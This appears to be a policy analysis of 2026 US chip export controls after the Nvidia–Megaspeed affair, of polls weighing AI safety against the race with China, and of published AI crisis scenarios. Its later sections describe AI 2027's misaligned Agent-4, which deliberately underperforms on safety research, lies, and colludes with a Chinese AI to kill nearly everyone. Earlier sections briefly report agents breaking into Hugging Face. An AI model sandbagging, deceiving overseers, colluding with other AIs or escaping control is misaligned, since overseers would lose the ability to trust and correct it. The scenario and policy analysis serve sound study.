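The claim about Alice Huang rests on classified surveillance, which anonymous officials described to reporters. China's Foreign Ministry called it "groundless speculation", according to Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. NPR said in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that it had not verified the claims, and Reuters could not confirm them either. The officials did not think Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence work, and he has denied giving her sensitive information. He resigned on 12 November after admitting a relationship he had not disclosed to Nvidia's board. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed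 it to.

Trump's briefers told him of the suspicion roughly a year before the story broke. He chose not to act, partly because he did not want to disrupt Nvidia's sales or trade relations with China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that a classified memo about the relationship went to Trump and other officials in May 2026. The accusation against China therefore changed very little while it was secret.

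### What the government did

| Date in 2026 | Step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| 23 November | The department adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | In force |
| 1–3 December | House and Senate committees question Jensen Huang | Inquiries continue |
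| 3 December | Congressional leaders finish clearing three chip bills for the annual defence bill | Not yet law |

The interim rule addresses a gap in the chip controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on those chips abroad. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, gives a figure of about 330 for Nvidia's more advanced chips. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American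 arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

Data centre operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked sites. They also need permission if they install chips for one customer and later rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so their deadline is 17 February 2027. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence too, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

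The rule may be open to legal challenge. The department had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Officials now maintain that the 2023 rules already forbade the practice, a claim that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

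The Entity List additions affect companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the department will refuse them licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips but did not find that any had done so. One of the companies is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The additions were the department's first since October 2025, and DeepSeek was still not on the list.

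Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, complained that the department had left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's best chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so he thought the listing would do almost nothing to keep them from Megaspeed. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing still matters because it brings a presumption of refusal, which is harsher than an ordinary licence requirement.

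The three bills would go further than the Commerce Department's measures.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips of the generation after the H200.
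- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to report their location.
- **The Match Act** would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bills on 3 December. He was the last legislator whose approval they needed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to publish the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. They would last longer than the interim rule, which a president could withdraw as part of a trade deal.

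### The hearings

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company making chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them.

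Legislators also blamed the administration. Mast had released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling the H200 to China. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

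Both sides at the Senate hearing cited the race with China to support their positions. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott told Huang that "losing this race is not an option". Huang wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI should run on American technology. His supporters can still argue, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* does, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected home market. That argument does not depend on what happened with Megaspeed, but few senators at the hearing wanted to hear it from Huang.

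### Whether the scandal caused the rule

Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote that the controversy over Jensen Huang had driven the remote-access rule, VOA reported. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, likewise calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The timing is consistent with these accounts, because the Commerce Department issued the rule 18 days after the Times report and four days after Huang resigned.

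But the scandal cannot explain why the government had a 132-page rule on remote access to issue, because officials had begun work on it much earlier. In August 2026, two months before the story broke, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described an effort already under way. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had passed it in January 2026.

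Public knowledge of Megaspeed may explain why the rule came out when it did. Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six people with knowledge of the discussions, report that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting chips. Nothing happened after the first two approvals, because Lutnick and one of his deputies resisted. On 5 November Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war, and his colleagues answered that China was already doing what he feared. After the third approval, the rule followed within 11 days and the Megaspeed listing within 18. The president, the commerce secretary and the proposals had not changed since May, but the public now knew about Megaspeed.

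The official announcement supports this account. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, took the unusual step of describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that his department and others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months.

A Commerce Department spokesperson denied part of the account, and some of the anonymous sources evidently disagreed with Lutnick. Trump also seems more likely to have approved the Megaspeed listing than a worldwide rule on data centres, which might have been almost ready anyway. Doshi is probably right about the timing, but the policy was older, like the surveillance powers that Congress adopted after September 11.

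The defence bill is a second test. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove from that year's bill the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. A year later the same Congress was ready to add three tougher bills that members had been working on for months. The scandal had discredited Nvidia, the bills' most effective opponent. But Republicans had also lost both chambers on 3 November, which gave them a reason to settle the terms of the chip controls before Democrats took over in January.

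### The same autumn, two speeds

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Nvidia and Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | 16 July | 29 October |
| Who took the blame | OpenAI | China, Megaspeed, Nvidia and the Commerce Department |
| First binding federal rule | None by early December | In force after 21 days |
| Bills in Congress | Two introduced, neither passed | Three cleared for the defence bill after 35 days |
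| What the measures would control | How developers test, report on and shut down AI systems | Where companies sell chips and rent out computing power |

Washington does not always move quickly when it can blame China. Nobody in Congress doubted that China was responsible for the Claude espionage campaign of 2025, but no rule followed. The wish to keep on good terms with Beijing also slowed the response to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. That morning he told reporters that one view in his cabinet was "you don't want to insult China" (Horsley 2026, *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*). China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two governments and promised to take "necessary measures".

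The larger difference was that export-control law already let the Commerce Department change the chip rules without a vote, whereas no statute lets an agency order an American developer to test or shut down a model. The parties also agreed about chips, while the bills that followed the intrusion stalled in a dispute over state laws. Politicians also found the Nvidia story hard to ignore because it involved a famous executive whose company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of his resignation.

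In September Speaker Mike Johnson cited the race with China as a reason not to rush to regulate AI. In November he supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because limits on developers might slow the United States, while limits on chip sales are meant to slow China. Bessent complained that chip leaks hurt "our great companies".

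Unlike the espionage case, the affair led to binding rules for an American company. Nvidia must now check who rents computing power from its foreign customers, and the defence bill would make it build location reporting into its chips. Nvidia's other changes, including a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, are voluntary. The new duties concern where chips go and who uses them, so American AI developers may train and release models as before. These developers now face fewer limits on paper, because the interim rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule, including its export category for the weights of advanced AI models. The Trump administration had already shelved that rule.

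## What Americans choose between AI safety and beating China

Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate AI. The warning would persuade voters only if they cared more about the American lead than about rules. Polls from that year suggest most Americans wanted both, but more chose the rules than the lead when pollsters made them pick one. The size of that preference depended heavily on the wording of the question, and very few people said AI had decided their vote.

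### What people want when nobody makes them choose

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults taken from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Forty-three per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers, by 54 to 34 per cent, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

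In Pew's survey, 12 per cent of respondents thought the United States was ahead in developing AI, 36 per cent thought China was, and a third were not sure. Many Americans may have been too pessimistic, since the best American models were well ahead of China's Kimi K3 when government testers compared their hacking ability that summer. A politician could use that pessimism to argue for faster AI development, as Kennedy used the supposed missile gap to argue for more defence spending.

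RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 38 per cent rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at ten out of ten. People more familiar with AI thought American leadership mattered more, but they were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry reflects general views of China as a competitor. If so, an AI incident that officials blamed on Beijing would add to a fear people already had.

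In September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked adults how important several aims should be for the government. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they could rate both highly.

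Many Americans wanted both AI safety and a lead over China in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet the most common wish was to slow AI down. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too, or if Washington held China back by withholding chips. Voters were divided by party on cooperation in a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

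### When a question makes them choose

On 9–10 March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 per cent and strict regulation for 33 per cent, while 23 per cent were not sure. The margin of error on that ten-point gap is roughly five points, so the lead was probably real. The wording also included a drawback of strict regulation but none of limited regulation, which should have helped the argument for racing China.

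A month later Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had found majorities both for stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness and for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities but mostly choose safety when they can't have both.

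The preference was less clear when a pollster asked about slowing AI itself. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. Respondents favoured pausing the development of more advanced models over continuing it by 48 to 31 per cent. Yet *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides respondents by their 2024 vote and shows that those on the left preferred a pause by 58 to 28 per cent, but those on the right by only 44 to 40.

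The same person may therefore give quite different answers about rules and about a slowdown. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them. The question offered no alternative policy, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when they see no other choice. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many of the 48 per cent in Politico's poll would probably have preferred the milder option of slowing down.

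### Polls from the two sides of the debate

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10–11 June by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards in every comparison, but the institute had made the option of no regulation easy to reject. The standards were to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while no regulation placed all responsibility on users, a position that few AI companies defend in public. Voluntary review, which is closer to what the White House later arranged, did better than no regulation but still lost heavily to mandatory standards.

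In the institute's own results, support for banning a local data centre depended on the alternative. It was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when it was one with mandatory safeguards.

In an earlier poll, in June 2024, the institute asked people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people who wanted protection from China could have chosen it for that reason.

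America's New Majority Project, founded by former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, emphasises the threat from China. In an undated poll, it asked people whether they preferred to limit rapid AI development or allow it, then raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader and asked again. This is the most direct test of the race argument in these polls, because the same people answered before and after hearing it.

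| Poll | Choice | For rules or limits | For speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| America's New Majority Project, before it raised China | Limit or allow rapid development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after it raised China | The same choice | 50% | 33% |
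| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Light regulation or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% |

Mentioning China cut the lead of limits over speed from 47 points to 17. Some respondents may have changed their answer because they could tell which answer the pollster wanted. The poll probably shows the race argument at its strongest, because it left out the opposing arguments people would hear in a real debate, such as a warning about accidents.

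A poll sponsor's interests don't always predict the result. In September 2025 Gallup polled Americans in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against its rivals. According to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 80 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The question did not mention that a rival might benefit from the delay.

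The AI Policy Institute found the widest partisan gap on export controls, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported. Five months before the Nvidia affair, majorities of both parties favoured the one kind of restriction that limits companies and also slows China.

### Before and after the July intrusion

A change in opinion after July is credible only if the same pollster asked the same question before and after. Two pollsters did, and neither found much change. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that this was roughly the same as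 in August 2025.

Neither question mentioned China, so the answers don't show whether the intrusion made people more willing to risk America's lead. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison also spans more than a year, so opinion could have shifted and then returned. Still, the two results suggest that news of the escaped agents, followed by alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, did not greatly change what Americans feared.

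Opinion of AI had soured before the intrusion. In July 2025, voters told Napolitan by 48 to 28 per cent that programs like ChatGPT were good for America, but in March 2026 they were evenly split at 39 per cent each. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. People who already expected harm may have seen the intrusion as confirmation.

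Even after the reports of rogue agents, a Quinnipiac poll in September found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. If investigators could not explain why an AI system had caused a disaster, many people might therefore be quicker to blame a hostile government than a machine that no one had directed.

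### How little AI decided in November

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, close to the result of NBC's exit poll on AI and data centres. In another post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal gave that figure at a Newsweek event, which Mills describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

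Both results can be right. An exit poll that asks whether data centres were a factor counts voters who cared about them along with other issues. Asked what drove their vote, the same people name the cost of living or the president. Local votes fit this explanation, since the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests on the question.

Respondents in the post-election polling still named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on. AI regulation has wide support but is a low priority for voters, which helps explain why a popular AI law can fail. A legislator who blocks one disappoints most voters a little but probably loses few votes, while the companies that oppose the law care a great deal. A crisis that killed people could quickly make regulation a higher priority for voters, even if the share who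 wanted it could not rise much.

### A warning about an arms race

Polls record opinions, whereas experiments can show what changes them. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare the answers. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this with messages about an AI arms race. Everyone in the study read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some people then read one of three short articles:

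- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to keep its lead over China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk of war.** The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

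In Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the U.S. should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, participants weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one statement was almost unrelated to their view of the other.

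Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinion. It reduced support for more military investment by 27 per cent, and people who read it were more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone warning about an arms race must explain that the two policies conflict. Hawking's article described the same danger but did not have the same effect, so a warning of war was not enough by itself. The experiment cannot show whether the speaker or the appeal to humanity made the difference.

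The "stay ahead" article may have failed because everyone had already read that a race with China was under way. The experiment therefore shows that repeating the race argument added little, but not that the argument has no influence. People may also respond differently now, because in 2018 few Americans had used a system like ChatGPT, and Musk was neither a political figure nor the owner of a leading AI company.

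### Rules in seven countries

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, left control to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so researchers can measure how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

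Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about four times the effect of either other feature. If the two aims appeared equally often, people chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. That preference is much narrower than 86 to 9, perhaps because people had to give up one thing to get another.

Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly, and they wanted governments rather than companies in charge. The voluntary accord of September 2026 conflicts with that preference, and Quinnipiac found the same month that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the preference was too small to be statistically significant.

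People in the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were also the least interested in international rules. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, Chinese respondents favoured national ones, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinion follows a country's competitive position, as it does in trade. If so, a treaty after an AI disaster would have less ready support in the two countries whose signatures mattered most. But none of the proposals came with the risk that a rival would pull ahead, so the experiment is weak evidence of what Americans would give up.

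### News of an attack, and a named attacker

Experiments on cyberattacks come closer to the politics of a crisis. In 2021 Keren Snider and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure, some of them deadly. People who saw the reports felt more threatened and supported stricter cybersecurity rules. Reports of deadly attacks mainly increased support for warning the public during an attack, while reports of attacks without deaths increased support for government oversight. Fear of an attack can therefore increase support for domestic rules, at least in a country that faces frequent security threats.

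A cyberattack can also build support for retaliation. Ryan Shandler and colleagues ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found that only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger explained the result better than anxiety or a sense of threat. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

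In an American survey experiment that Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin published in 2023, people were also less willing to retaliate when it was uncertain who was responsible for an attack. An intelligence report that blamed Beijing with low confidence might therefore win little support for a military response, though it could still win enough for sanctions.

### An experiment that varied the culprit

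Zhang and Dafoe did not describe an incident, Lundgren and Tallberg did not name a culprit, and the cyberattack studies did not ask about rules for AI developers. An experiment that did all three could test the prediction that blaming an American company leads to regulation and blaming China leads to a faster race.

Researchers could use the imagined January blackout, in which an AI agent cuts the power. Every participant would read the same account of the damage, but the cause would vary at random:

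- an American company's agent installed a faulty update
- hackers working for the Chinese state directed the agent
- a criminal gang directed the agent
- investigators did not yet know

Participants would then rate policies separately, including licences for American AI developers, a government power to shut down models, sanctions on Chinese companies and public money to speed up American AI. Finally, they would choose between strict rules and keeping the lead over China. If the two predictions are right, support for licences will be highest in the version with the faulty update, and support for sanctions and public money will be highest in the version with Chinese hackers. If support for licences is equally high in both, the cause of the crisis matters less to the public than politicians assume.

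About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference between two versions, so the experiment would need about 1,600 people for all four, fewer than Politico's poll. A larger survey could also show half of each group a party leader's statement that rules would help China. Testing whether this statement cut support by ten points more in one version than in another would take about 800 people in each of the eight groups, or about 6,400 in all.

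The policy questions would need careful wording because general support for safety rules is already high. If 86 per cent support them before any incident, even a disaster can add at most 14 points, and answers to the different versions would look alike. Questions that include a trade-off, like Napolitan's, would leave more room for opinion to change. Researchers should also ask the same people again two weeks later, since anger might fade faster than a belief about who was to blame.

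Even a clear result would show only what the public prefers, and Congress would have to pass any new law. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. Congressional staff resemble that group more than the average voter, so researchers should run the same experiment on them.

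## Crises in published AI scenarios and war games

Some researchers try to work out what officials would first decide after an AI crisis by writing detailed scenarios. Others run war games in which players act as ministers, generals and company executives. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows the American and Chinese governments month by month into a crisis over an AI that its developer can't trust. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

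Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. He and his co-authors wrote their scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they restarted from scratch many times. They invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its models for AI research, so each model helps build a better one. By early 2027, its new model, Agent-2, can triple how fast the company improves its algorithms.

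### A theft that speeds up the race

In the scenario AI 2027, China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and starts merging its AI companies' research under DeepCent in 2026. Its spies believe they will get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2. An AI program that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual transfer, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable".

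Shortly before the theft, the president considered nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers from the technology industry talked him out of it, so he only added security requirements to the company's defence contract. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

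In May the government begins to require security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, as well as staff sympathetic to concerns about AI safety, whom officials fear might become whistleblowers. Blaming China therefore leads to binding duties for an American developer, but those duties protect its secrets and remove some of the people most likely to warn about its models. When rival American companies ask in July for rules to slow OpenBrain, the president already sides with OpenBrain.

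### The leaked memo and the vote

By September 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is helping to design its own successor. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. When testers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety research tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. The safety team wants to go back to an older model. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

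In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to *The New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. The White House also worries about job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. It amends the company's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

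| | Theft of Agent-2 | Leaked memo about Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the blame | China | OpenBrain and its AI |
| How sure people are | Almost certain | Researchers disagree |
| Government response | Tighter security at OpenBrain, cyberattacks on DeepCent | A joint committee that can stop OpenBrain from using the model |

The story then splits into two versions. In one, the ten-member committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other, two members vote differently and it decides 6–4 to slow down. The evidence, the leak and DeepCent's distance behind are the same in both. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both exist in the other version too. The scenario therefore shows that the decision could go either way, but doesn't identify anything that would make officials choose caution.

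In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. A month later, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In October, the company's supporters had argued that its two-month lead was too small to risk. By November the lead was three months, and they thought it too valuable to give up. Treating both a small lead and a larger one as reasons to continue can justify racing at almost any time. The two countries' AIs secretly cooperate, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

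When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the copies separately until their lies contradict one another. This finally gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In the other ending, nobody looks hard enough to find that evidence. Officials who insisted on proof before slowing down could likewise prevent the investigation needed to find it.

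Even in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the race soon resumes. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer model that speeds up research 20 times rather than 70, and DeepCent catches up. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and make them sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 per cent. Talks with China fail because neither government trusts the other or wants to be seen as giving in. In February 2028 the president chooses to race for military dominance. Congress pays workers who have lost their jobs but passes no AI safety law, and the AIs negotiate a peace in July.

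### How likely the authors thought it was

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the story shows "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely timing, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. Lifland, a competitive forecaster and co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, such as government involvement, and then had to invent details that were each unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that the AI would adopt the particular goals it has in the story.

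A detailed story is improbable even when every step is plausible. If, for illustration, the theft, the discovery of misalignment, the leak and the government's takeover of oversight each had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all four happening would be only 24 per cent. Lifland also pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event each month will leave out anything extraordinary. Yet an event with a 3 per cent chance each month has about a 52 per cent chance of happening within two years.

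The team finished the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what, from the same starting point, would most likely keep humans in control. Lifland said they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a longer slowdown that did not depend on luck, but could not find political assumptions they believed. That is evidence about the limits of their imagination, and other writers might succeed.

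### Government projects and threats of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a larger role for the US government than *AI 2027* does in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to react late, as they had to COVID-19, and then to run some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also favoured such a project because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence safely. In *AI 2027*, the president rejects nationalisation in February and takes partial control only in the autumn.

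*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) bases one of its four scenarios on Aschenbrenner's account and one by Dario Amodei. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, rate the level of each kind of risk in each scenario.

| Scenario | What governments do | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
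|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States races for global control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead and face few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals slow one another down with threats | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

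These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt. The researchers do not trace how a particular disaster would lead to any of the four scenarios, but they want governments to build the inspections, laws and chip controls for a halt before there is political will to use them. The PATRIOT Act supports that advice, since officials had proposed most of its powers before September 11.

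The sabotage scenario resembles a strategy that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this strategy, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect rivals to disable its project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres.

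Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage works only within a narrow range of security. AI projects must be secure enough to keep models from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and disrupt it. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese site is too well protected for the first American attacks to succeed, and in the slowdown ending, later attacks cut DeepCent's pace by 25 to 40 per cent without stopping it. Deterrence could also make an accident more dangerous. If a data centre caught fire, a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival before anyone had found the cause.

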